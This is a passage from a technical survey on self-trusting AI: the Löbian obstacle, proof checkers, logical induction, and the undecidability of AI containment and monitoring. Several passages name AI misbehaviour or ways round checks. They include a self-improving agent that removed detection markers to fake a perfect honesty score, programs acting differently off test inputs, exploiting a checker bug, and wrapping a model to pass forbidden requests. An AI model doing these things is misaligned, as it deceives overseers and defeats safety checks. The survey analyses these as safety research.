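| Reflectively coherent | A is "every number n has property P", and for every n it is provable that n has P | No |
| Disjunctive | Either A is true or A is provable | No |

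In the naturalistic case, the machine can ask its assistant for the proof and check every line. It has to do this even though it knows in advance that the proof will be valid. Similarly, an agent that reads in its own notebook that it proved A last week can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true.

Allowing the machine to act when it proves □A, as well as when it proves A, handles these cases and the reflective one. It doesn't help in the other two, because the machine may be unable to prove even □A. In the reflectively coherent case, it may also be unable to prove A, no matter how long it works.

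Telling the machine to ignore "it is provable that" wherever it occurs would be dangerous. PA proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Deleting both mentions of provability turns this theorem into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

### Assertibility

Weaver's solution is to give the theory a new predicate. Write W(A) for "A is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A. The main axioms are:

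- If A, then W(A).
- If W(A → B) and W(A), then W(B).
- W("A or B") holds exactly when W(A) or W(B) does.
- W("every n has P") holds exactly when W("n has P") holds for every n.

A further axiom states that these axioms, and the theory's other axioms, are assertible. The theory does not assume that every sentence involving W is either true or false. It also leaves out the step from W(A) to A, which Weaver calls release.

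A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why. If L is true, then it is assertible by the first axiom, but also not assertible by its definition. So L is false. With release, W(L) would imply L, so L could not be assertible, which would make L true and give a contradiction. Without release, the argument shows only that L is false and reaches no contradiction.

The resulting theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because the theory cannot derive its consistency from the statement that its consistency is assertible.

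Weaver then changes the rule for action so that whenever A permits an action, W(A) permits it too. This handles all four cases. In the first two, the machine has □A, and W(A) follows. In the reflectively coherent case, each instance is provable and therefore assertible, so the general statement is assertible by the last axiom in the list. In the disjunctive case, A and □A each imply W(A), so W(A) holds either way.

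By itself, though, the theory's proof that its own theorems are assertible gives very little assurance. All the axioms for W would still hold if every sentence were assertible, including 0 = 1. Weaver gives an example that starts from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The theory then proves that 0 = 1 is provable, and hence that it is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is then assertible, and the new rule allows the machine to take any action.

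A separate theorem of Weaver's shows that the rule is safe if the original theory of arithmetic is sound, because the enlarged theory then never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. People can rely on this theorem only if they already believe that the original theory is sound. In effect, when the designers write the rule, they infer "true" from "assertible" on the machine's behalf.

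Letting a successor act is harder, because the parent must approve all of the successor's future judgments at once. Weaver assigns successive agents the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 greater than the next. The first agent acts only if it can prove the goal statement with "it is assertible that" placed in front of it κ₁ times. Its successor needs only κ₂ repetitions. The first agent can prove that whatever its successor proves is assertible, which adds one repetition and brings the total to κ₁.

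Ordinary natural numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, so these numbers can't all be ordinary. The theory is still consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of them. Weaver thought the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed it, was unlikely to have a solution without such nonstandard features.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the logic of belief until Löb's theorem no longer follows. Its agents have consistent beliefs and strong evidence for them, but they don't always know whether they know something. This may describe people better. Weakening the logic doesn't help Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like PA. The conditions that Löb's theorem needs are provable facts about such a theory, so the agent cannot drop them.

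### Keeping a fixed checker

A much simpler reply is that nobody needs to trust the successor. The designers can put a proof checker between the AI and everything it can use to affect the world, so that every action requires a proof of safety that the checker accepts. The AI can then change in any way, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The system could require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement. It could also compare the two programs to check that the code that handles replacements, including the proof checker, is unchanged. The designers have to establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. To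 establish the second, they have to go beyond the checker's own logic, but only once, however many updates follow.

This works best when the AI can check safety one action at a time. It doesn't need to know what its successors will do to prove that an action doesn't overwrite the file, and if no single action overwrites the file, the file stays intact forever. But if the goal is to get the button pressed, whether the AI can leave the button alone now depends on what the successor does later. A proof about the present action then has to include a proof about the successor, and the Löbian obstacle returns.

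The same problem also arises if the AI is to build a second robot with its own copy of the checker. Building the robot is an action, so the original checker requires a proof that the results will be safe. The AI would have to prove that whatever the copy approves is safe, which is line 2 again. The designers can add a rule that permits any machine controlled by an exact copy, but then they have to vouch for that rule themselves. Weaver suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the second agent may prove theorems but not act.

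The main drawback of a fixed checker is that the AI can't freely change it. The AI can still make some changes, such as switching to a faster checker that accepts no new theorems. The old logic can often prove that a new program meets this condition. Milawa replaces its own checker in this way.

If the checker uses a logic T, the AI cannot prove in T that a stronger logic, T with an additional axiom, is sound, because T would then prove its own consistency. Even if the AI had excellent reasons to believe the axiom, people would have to decide whether to add it. This limit probably matters little in ordinary engineering, since the large verification projects that have succeeded so far all worked within a fixed logic.

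Fallenstein and Kumar show what it would take to let the system change its own replacement mechanism. Their method resembles the one with κ, and they implemented it in the theorem prover HOL4. Roughly, if a new version comes with a proof of safety that assumes t nested inaccessible cardinals, they can conclude that it is safe by assuming t + 1 of them. The extra cardinal allows one use of the reflection principle. Each replacement also leaves one fewer future update to account for, so the two changes cancel out and the same requirement works for every version.

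The designers still have to assume that such a nested series exists for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in a model of set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, an infinite set much larger than the first inaccessible ones. Set theorists study the assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists, but it goes far beyond the standard axioms.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, revives the fixed checker now that language models can propose changes to a program along with proofs about them. In one example, a program can modify the interpreter that runs it, but only with a proof that the modified interpreter still does everything the original did. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The system refuses a change that would double every numerical result,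 because that change cannot be proved to preserve the original's behavior.

Amin's system has several levels, each with a "gate" that accepts or rejects changes. The program can change a gate's criteria as long as the gate one level up accepts the change. But the proofs are in Lean, so the system still depends on Lean's kernel to check them, and the program can't change the kernel.

That kernel can have bugs, as Lean's developers found repeatedly in the summer of 2026. If nobody could change the checker, an AI that discovered such a bug could use it to get any action approved, and so could all its successors. So someone outside the system needs to be able to repair the checker, and everyone who relies on it has to trust that person too.

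## Do these limits bind systems that learn or reason with probabilities?

The agents studied in work on the Löbian obstacle act only on proofs. Most AI systems learn from data, make guesses and sometimes contradict themselves. Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't apply to such a system until someone has identified a formal theory in it, or at least a set of beliefs that behaves like one.

### When software counts as a formal system

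One can list the sentences that any program asserts by running it on every possible input, for longer and longer, and writing down each assertion. If the program uses random numbers, one can list everything it has some chance of asserting. William Craig showed in 1953 that any listable set of sentences has the same consequences as some set of axioms that a program can check. So one can always extract a formal system from a program, but Gödel's theorems limit what the program asserts only if its set of assertions is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and includes everything that follows logically from its members.

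A language model that generates unrestricted text fails at least two of these conditions. Its assertions almost certainly contradict one another. They also aren't closed under logical deduction, because a model with a maximum answer length can produce only finitely many texts, while even a single sentence has infinitely many consequences. So no theorem prevents a chatbot from stating that everything it says is true, but that statement deserves about as much trust as its other unsupported statements.

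Gödel's theorems do apply if an assertion counts only once a proof checker has accepted it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, and the researchers relied on a theorem only once Lean's kernel had checked it. If Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel is correct, neither the agents nor people can get the kernel to accept a proof of that logic's consistency.

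Löb's theorem can also apply to a system whose beliefs are not theorems of anything, because the theorem's proof uses only a few properties of □. The logician Raymond Smullyan pointed out in the 1980s that one can read □A as "the agent believes A". The three derivability conditions then state that the agent believes whatever its logic proves, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and, if it believes something, believes that it does (positive introspection). *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief satisfy all three conditions and also let the agent conclude that it does not believe a contradiction. If such an agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem makes it believe everything.

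Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection, which blocks Löb's theorem but doesn't make his logics safe for self-referential sentences. They still assume that whatever the agent knows is true, and that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. Suppose a sentence L is equivalent to "if the agent knows L, then A", where A is any sentence. If the agent knows L, then L is true, so A follows. This proves "if the agent knows L, then A", which is equivalent to L, so the logic proves L too. The agent therefore knows L, and A follows. This argument doesn't use positive introspection. It is a version of the Knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960.

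### Probabilities with a small tolerance

Assigning probabilities to sentences does not by itself remove the paradoxes if the system's language can also talk about those probabilities. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a short proof that exact self-knowledge is still impossible. The proof assumes that every sentence the theory proves has probability 1, and that if a sentence has probability 1, so does the statement that it has probability 1.

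Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then so would "λ has probability 1", which implies that λ is false. Both λ and its negation would then have probability 1, which is impossible. So λ does not have probability 1. But λ is equivalent to this conclusion, so the theory has proved λ, and λ has probability 1 after all.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided this by allowing a small tolerance. Their reflection scheme covers every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

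> If a < P(A) < b, then the system gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(A) < b".

Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this, and so of G. If P(G) were above 1/2, it would be certain that G is false. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and in any narrower range around 1/2, but it assigns a probability of 1/2 to P(G) being slightly below 1/2.

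Tarski's theorem rules out a definition of truth within arithmetic, but an extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that a language can contain its own probability function. It argues that very little is lost by using probability instead of truth, because people already have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain.

Löb's theorem fails for such a system. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025, *Understanding Trust*). Christiano's scheme shows why if □A is read as "A has probability of at least 99%". The counterpart of Löb's theorem would then be that a system certain of □A → A must give A a probability of at least 99%. But if P(A) is 1/2, the scheme makes the system certain that P(A) is less than 99%. The system is therefore certain that □A is false, and so certain of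 □A → A, but it still gives A a probability of only 1/2.

PA cannot do the same. If it proved that even one sentence was unprovable in PA, it would also prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. The proof of Löb's theorem also fails in two places. If A and A → B each have a probability of 99%, B may have a probability of only 98%. Because of the tolerance, a system that assigns A a probability of exactly 99% also need not be sure that it assigns A at least 99%.

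However, no program can compute these probabilities. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists, but the theorem gives no way to calculate it. The difficulty arises even without reflection. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that if probabilities obey the laws of logic and every theorem of PA has probability 1, then the correct output of every computation that finishes has probability 1 too.

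Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities to within 1/4. One could then write a program q that uses its own text to estimate the probability of "q outputs 0". If the estimate is above 1/2, q outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. If q outputs 0, the true probability is 1, so the estimate is at least 3/4 and q outputs 1. If q outputs 1, the true probability is 0, so the estimate is at most 1/4 and q outputs 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no program can calculate such probabilities to within 1/4.

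Stronger requirements can make the probabilities impossible even to define in arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider a well-known framework in which every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which no formula can do. When they base the probabilities on provability instead, a formula can define them, but still no program can compute them.

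### Logical induction

A program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements must therefore be wrong about some provable ones, at least at first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program, called a logical inductor, that improves its probabilities as it runs. It receives a few theorems each day from a slow theorem prover and is designed to assign sensible probabilities to sentences before the prover reaches them.

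"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means anybody can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The inductor must set prices so that no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can generate makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Each day the algorithm considers a growing collection of strategies and finds prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing.

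If a logical inductor kept giving a 30% probability to claims such as "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader could profit by repeatedly selling the overpriced shares. The price therefore settles near 10% for large n, unless some fast method can predict the digits. Self-referential sentences don't cause a contradiction. For the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents as n grows. If it stayed clearly below, the sentence would be true and traders could profit by buying it. They can't profit from knowing which side of 80 cents the price is on, because the rules require their trades to change gradually with the price.

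Each day's probabilities are computable, but the limits they approach are not. Similarly, a much simpler program can answer "runs forever" about any given program until it detects that the program has stopped, then change its answer to "halts". Its answer is eventually right for every program, but while a program is still running, nobody can tell in general whether the current answer is final.

Logical inductors can also come to believe that theories are consistent. Suppose the theorem prover works in PA, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. This probability approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true for any other consistent theory with checkable axioms, even one much stronger than PA. Each of these limited statements has a proof in PA that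 checks every case, but the inductor learns the pattern and becomes confident long before anyone could finish the checking.

The inductor never becomes certain that PA has no contradiction of any length. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes that statement, and the inductor's probability for it approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor's confidence in the length-limited statements can also be mistaken at any given time. If a theory's shortest contradiction is extremely long, an inductor may be nearly sure for a very long time that none exists.

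The self-trust theorem comes closest to what the agents of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff lacked. The inductor's present probability for A, given that it will assign A a probability above 90% on some later day, is at least about 90%, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. It doesn't need to know what it will conclude later or why. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the inductor has access to its future beliefs only with limited precision, so the 90% threshold has to be slightly blurred.

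There is no useful bound on how long an inductor takes to reach this kind of trust, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a particular decision tomorrow. It also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, not those of a successor that runs a different algorithm. The algorithm doesn't make decisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

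### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

An agent may trust its later beliefs and still want to change how it will act on them. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would not want to make such a change. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

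In one version, called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy, which specifies a response to every observation it might make. For each available action that modifies the agent, there is another that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron. The fairness assumption is that only outward behaviour affects the agent's expected utility. Under this assumption, the agent can do just as well without modifying itself, by choosing to behave as its modified self would, so it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

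The researchers find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation has already settled everything the agent will ever do, leaving it no later decisions to trust. An agent facing hard problems would have to work out some of them as they arose.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while uncertain about its other responses, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent has to press either a red or a green button on each of two tries. Someone wipes its memory between tries but tells it which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other try, it presses red on this one. It would do better to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

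To rule out such cases, the second theorem adds a coordination assumption. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good on its own. Under the coordination and fairness assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues complain that this result relies too much on the coordination assumption. They say the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

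A third theorem replaces these two assumptions with five narrower ones:

- Changing a later response has the same expected utility as behaving identically now and making that later response anyway.
- Each self-modification changes only one response, and does not cause further self-modifications.
- The agent knows its own decision rule, though not what the rule will choose.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
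- When the agent relies on its rule to find the best action, it expects a result at least as good as if it already knew which action was best.

This is closer to trusting a successor whose actions you can't predict. The last assumption is still very strong. The researchers compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

They call all these results mathematical sketches. The theorems also don't show that the agent is safe, since an agent with a harmful goal would have just as little reason to change itself.

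The third theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's scheme could make these consistent, but no program can compute its probabilities. Logical induction is computable, but it is hard to combine with updateless decisions, because an updateless agent judges everything by its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and Martín Soto had tried to combine the two, but their work did not produce a theorem of this kind.

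### Limited memory and time

Real computers can only search for proofs up to some length, but this does not give them a practical way around Löb's theorem. For a single sentence A and a single number k, a theory such as PA always proves "if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A", because every string up to that length can be checked. But the number of strings grows exponentially with k, and an agent that could check them all could find the proofs itself and would not need to trust another agent's.

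A practical agent would need one short argument that works for every k. Critch shows that this runs into Löb's theorem again. Roughly, let A(k) be a statement about the number k:

> Suppose a theory proves that, for every k, if A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then A(k) is true. Then the theory also proves A(k) for every sufficiently large k.

So limiting the length of proofs doesn't give the agent a general reason to trust them. The bounded theorem can also be useful, because it allows programs to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Critch's FairBot reads the other player's program and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other player will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects.

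Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large, although one might expect both to defect because each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and without a hint all of them got it wrong at first. To see why the copies cooperate, let A(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If A(k) has a short enough proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes A(k) true. The theory can prove this for every k, so by the bounded theorem it proves A(k) when k is large, with a proof short enough for both copies to find.

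Critch's proof assumes that the theory can confirm the validity of any n-symbol proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to n. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues removed this assumption for one theory, PA with two extra symbols for the players' actions. They prove that the second proof's length is at most polynomial in n, and that this bound is enough for the bounded theorem. Lean has checked the whole argument.

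Another difficulty with a limited proof search is that, when it fails, a proof of what the program does next can be too long for the search to have found. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the theory is sound, the program can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so it defects. One can prove that it defects by going through the whole failed search, but any proof must have more than k symbols, or the program would have found it.

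This can leave the outcome of a game unknown. Suppose FairBot meets a program that cooperates with everyone except one opponent. That program looks for a proof that FairBot is this opponent, finds none, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that the other program's search, which has the same limit, will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. A player with a larger limit could prove that the search fails, but nobody knows how much larger the limit has to be.

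### Arguments that can be overturned

People often have good reasons to believe mathematical claims that they can't prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), written at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose a "heuristic estimator" that would use such reasons. It would always give a best guess based on the arguments it has received, and a later argument could change that guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a claim until it has a valid proof or disproof.

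Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Accounting for known correlations between the two events raises this estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning is badly wrong for primes that differ by 1 if it ignores that one of the two numbers is always even. It then predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1.

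A heuristic argument isn't supposed to guarantee its conclusion, so an estimator that uses such arguments doesn't need the counterpart of a reflection principle, "if there is an argument for A, then A". But the estimator is less safe than a proof checker when the arguments come from an untrusted source. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who looks for misleading heuristic arguments will usually find some, because even valid arguments can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

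In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. Logical induction doesn't provide one. An inductor would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because it was given the argument above. It would learn to rely on such arguments only after they had led to many good predictions.

### From the Gödel machine to testing

Self-improving AI systems have also moved from proof to evidence. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its surroundings, its goal and its own code. It makes a change only after proving that the change has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. If the change includes a new proof searcher that will decide on later changes using the same axioms, the program faces the Löbian obstacle when it tries to prove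 in general that the new searcher's decisions will be good.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving systems have given up on such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a coding agent that uses a language model to rewrite its own program, but not the model's weights. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its developers reported that its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

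Later systems choose between versions differently. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how good a version's descendants will be, since a version with a mediocre score may still lead to better ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in separate periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. Neither system has to prove that a change is an improvement, so Löb's theorem doesn't block the change.

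Tests give a weaker kind of assurance. Suppose a new version completes 300 tasks without a failure, and these are a random sample of the tasks it will face. A version that fails on 1% or more of such tasks would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300. But if it fails on one task in a million, 300 tests will almost certainly miss the problem. The calculation also becomes unreliable if the developers use the same tests to choose among many versions.

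A high score may not even reflect the ability the developers wanted to measure. One experiment scored versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine on whether they falsely claimed to have used their tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program relied on.

Duclaux and colleagues note that if people see a program's behaviour only on certain test inputs, it can do anything on other inputs without their noticing. Testing discourages a program from behaving differently elsewhere only if it can't tell the tests from real use. A Gödel machine's proof would also cover the untested inputs, but only if its axioms described the world correctly.

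## Does undecidability rule out checking whether an AI is safe?

No program can determine from code, for every AI, whether that AI would ever do harm. The proof takes only a few lines given the halting theorem. If such a program could exist, testing would matter much less.

### The reduction from halting

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, assume that harming people is a definite action, which a program takes by calling HarmHumans(). For any program P and input I, they build a new program:

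```
HaltHarm(P, I):
    run P on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

P runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody. If P stops, HaltHarm goes on to its second line and does harm. If P runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches that line and is harmless.

Now suppose that some checker could correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program does harm when run on that input. To find out whether P halts on I, one could run the checker on HaltHarm(P, I). "Harmful" would mean that P halts, and "harmless" would mean that it runs forever. This would decide halting for every program, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. The proof does not depend on an AI consulting or outwitting its checker.

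Like the halting theorem, this result leaves open whether any particular program is safe and whether somebody can prove it. If P is the program for Euclid's method given earlier, HaltHarm(P, I) is clearly harmful, because Euclid's method always stops. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point within weeks of the article's publication, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

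Alfonseca and colleagues recognize that some programs are predictable. To apply the theorem to a superintelligent AI, they add the assumption that it can run any program, including programs that call HarmHumans(). Whether a single AI does harm is then a separate question for each of infinitely many inputs. If the AI receives the text of HaltHarm(P, I) and runs it, it harms humans if and only if P halts on input I.

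CSER replies that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. People can also carry out any program in principle, given enough paper and time, but they don't carry out arbitrary programs in practice.

Even an AI that does run arbitrary programs can be provably safe. For example, an AI could run any program it receives and display the result, but give the program no way to call HarmHumans(). It could compute anything a computer can compute, yet proving that it never makes the call wouldn't require predicting which programs will halt. Web browsers use the same idea when they run untrusted code in a "sandbox", although real sandboxes have bugs. The undecidability in HaltHarm comes from connecting an arbitrary computation to a harmful action, and designers have some control over that connection.

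The claim that superintelligence "cannot be contained" also depends on a strict definition of containment, under which the control system must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Keeping the machine switched off would prevent all harm, but it would not count as containment because it also blocks harmless runs. A monitor could let HaltHarm run and refuse the call to HarmHumans() if it came, without predicting whether it would. In practice, harmful actions don't come labelled, so a monitor has to recognise them, which is a serious problem but a different one from the halting problem.

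Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice people will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This doesn't follow either, because a checker that rejects every program it can't settle never has to approve a harmful one.

They also compare the task with finding "busy beavers", the halting machines of a given size that write the most symbols. About 40 five-state machines were unresolved when they wrote, and they argued that a superintelligent machine would be harder to analyse. It probably would be, but mathematicians have since resolved all the five-state machines, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that for each fixed number of states some program gives the right answers.

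### What designers can give up

Completeness is the easiest requirement to give up. A simple sound checker might approve a program only if its text contains no call to HarmHumans() and no means of making one indirectly. It never approves a harmful program, but it rejects HaltHarm(P, I) even when P runs forever. Type checkers in many programming languages work this way and reject some programs that would have run without error. The programmer then rewrites the program until the checker accepts it. This takes some effort and occasionally makes the program slower, but programmers can still write useful software.

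Another approach is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. Whoever supplies a program does the difficult part by also supplying a proof that it is safe. The supplier could be an AI, and as with the proofs that Claude wrote, nobody would have to trust it. However, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the AI can't take a safe action if the proof is more complex than the checker allows.

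Even with no limit on the length of proofs, a checker that requires proofs will miss infinitely many harmless programs. The argument is much like Dowek's proof of incompleteness. Suppose a sound theory T could prove that each harmless program of the HaltHarm kind is harmless. One could then decide whether P halts on I by running it while searching for a proof in T that HaltHarm(P, I) is harmless, since either P would halt or the search would find a proof. Halting is undecidable, so at least one harmless program has no such proof in T. Adding useless lines to that program produces infinitely many more, because a proof that any padded version is harmless would easily give a proof for the original.

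One such program is a variant of the 748-state machine described earlier. It searches for a contradiction in T and calls HarmHumans() if it finds one.

Nobody would want to deploy a program like this. Missing infinitely many programs is also less serious than it sounds, because adding useless lines to one missed program is enough to produce infinitely many. The argument gives no reason to think a useful AI would be among the programs the checker misses, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI has a short proof either.

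Designers can also ask about a limited period. "Does this program do harm within an hour, on this input?" is decidable, because one can run the program in a simulation for an hour and watch. The answer doesn't cover later hours or other inputs. An AI that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead is easier to analyse for the same reason, but Gumbau Mezquita notes that it may not account for the long-term consequences of its actions.

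Finally, they can build a system to be easy to verify, as people who verify software often do. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This method can produce infinitely many systems. However, it is of little help with an AI that has already been trained, and not every property survives when parts are combined.

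Melo and colleagues themselves describe how to misuse a safe model. One program translates a forbidden request into a form the model will accept, and another translates the model's answer back. The model may behave properly on every input it receives while the whole system does what the model's designers wanted to prevent. Halting doesn't have this problem, because if two steps each finish, running one after the other finishes too.

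### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues want AIs to have a built-in guarantee of halting. An ordinary neural network already has one, since it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input is L bits long, there are only 2^L possible inputs. One could run the network on each of them and use a second program, the judge, to decide whether every output is acceptable.

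This makes the question decidable, but hardly practical to answer. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 bits, so checking every such image at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output and replacing any it rejects with a harmless default, so that nobody has to check the network in advance. Filtering takes time and may make the answers less useful, and it works only as well as the judge does. They say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that sees one output at a time could also miss harm that comes from several outputs together.

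A language model that runs repeatedly as an agent may never stop, even though each run does. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, which guarantees halting. They also suggest giving the agent a goal in which the penalty for continuing eventually outweighs any reward. This gives the agent a reason to halt but doesn't guarantee that it will, because a trained system may not pursue its intended goal perfectly.

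Even when halting is decidable for a system, its other properties can be undecidable, contrary to what they say. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs P on I for n steps, and outputs "bad" if P has stopped by then and "good" otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it outputs "bad" for some n exactly if P halts on I. So no checker can decide, for all programs of this kind, whether they ever output "bad".

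Recurrent neural networks, which read an input of any length one item at a time, are a similar case. They always finish when the input is finite, but *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), includes a proof that the "emptiness problem" (whether a network accepts any input at all) is undecidable for them. The argument of Melo and colleagues works for ordinary networks because both the input size and the running time are limited.

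### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues with a different result, which Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as towns and the roads that connect them. A sentence like "every town has a road to another town" is true in some finite structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no program can correctly decide, for every sentence, whether it is on that list.

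The proof again uses halting. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence stating that the objects form a record of the machine's run from its start until it halts. The objects stand for moments in time and positions on the machine's tape, and the relations give its state and the symbols on the tape. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly if the machine halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly if the machine runs forever. A program that could list all the sentences true in every finite structure could therefore be used to list all the machines that run forever. One could then decide whether a machine halts by running it while watching for it to appear on the list.

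Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines that halt doesn't help. An AI that can modify itself may turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, so a safety guarantee would have to cover them all.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't refute Melo and colleagues. Their example is one network with inputs of a fixed size, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed finite structure is safe. Exhaustive search also works for all structures up to a given size, since there are essentially only finitely many. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, no matter how the AI rewrites itself. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the system's size has no limit, for instance because the AI can keep acquiring hardware.

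Even then, the theorem rules out only a general method for all sentences. People can still prove that many individual sentences hold in every finite structure. For example, if finitely many people stand in a line, somebody is last, and induction proves this for a line of any length. A designer might likewise prove that a particular AI stays safe on hardware of any size.

Gumbau Mezquita has a better objection, which doesn't depend on Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Even for one finite structure, checking some kinds of safety property is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Melo and colleagues agree that their exhaustive check is impractical.

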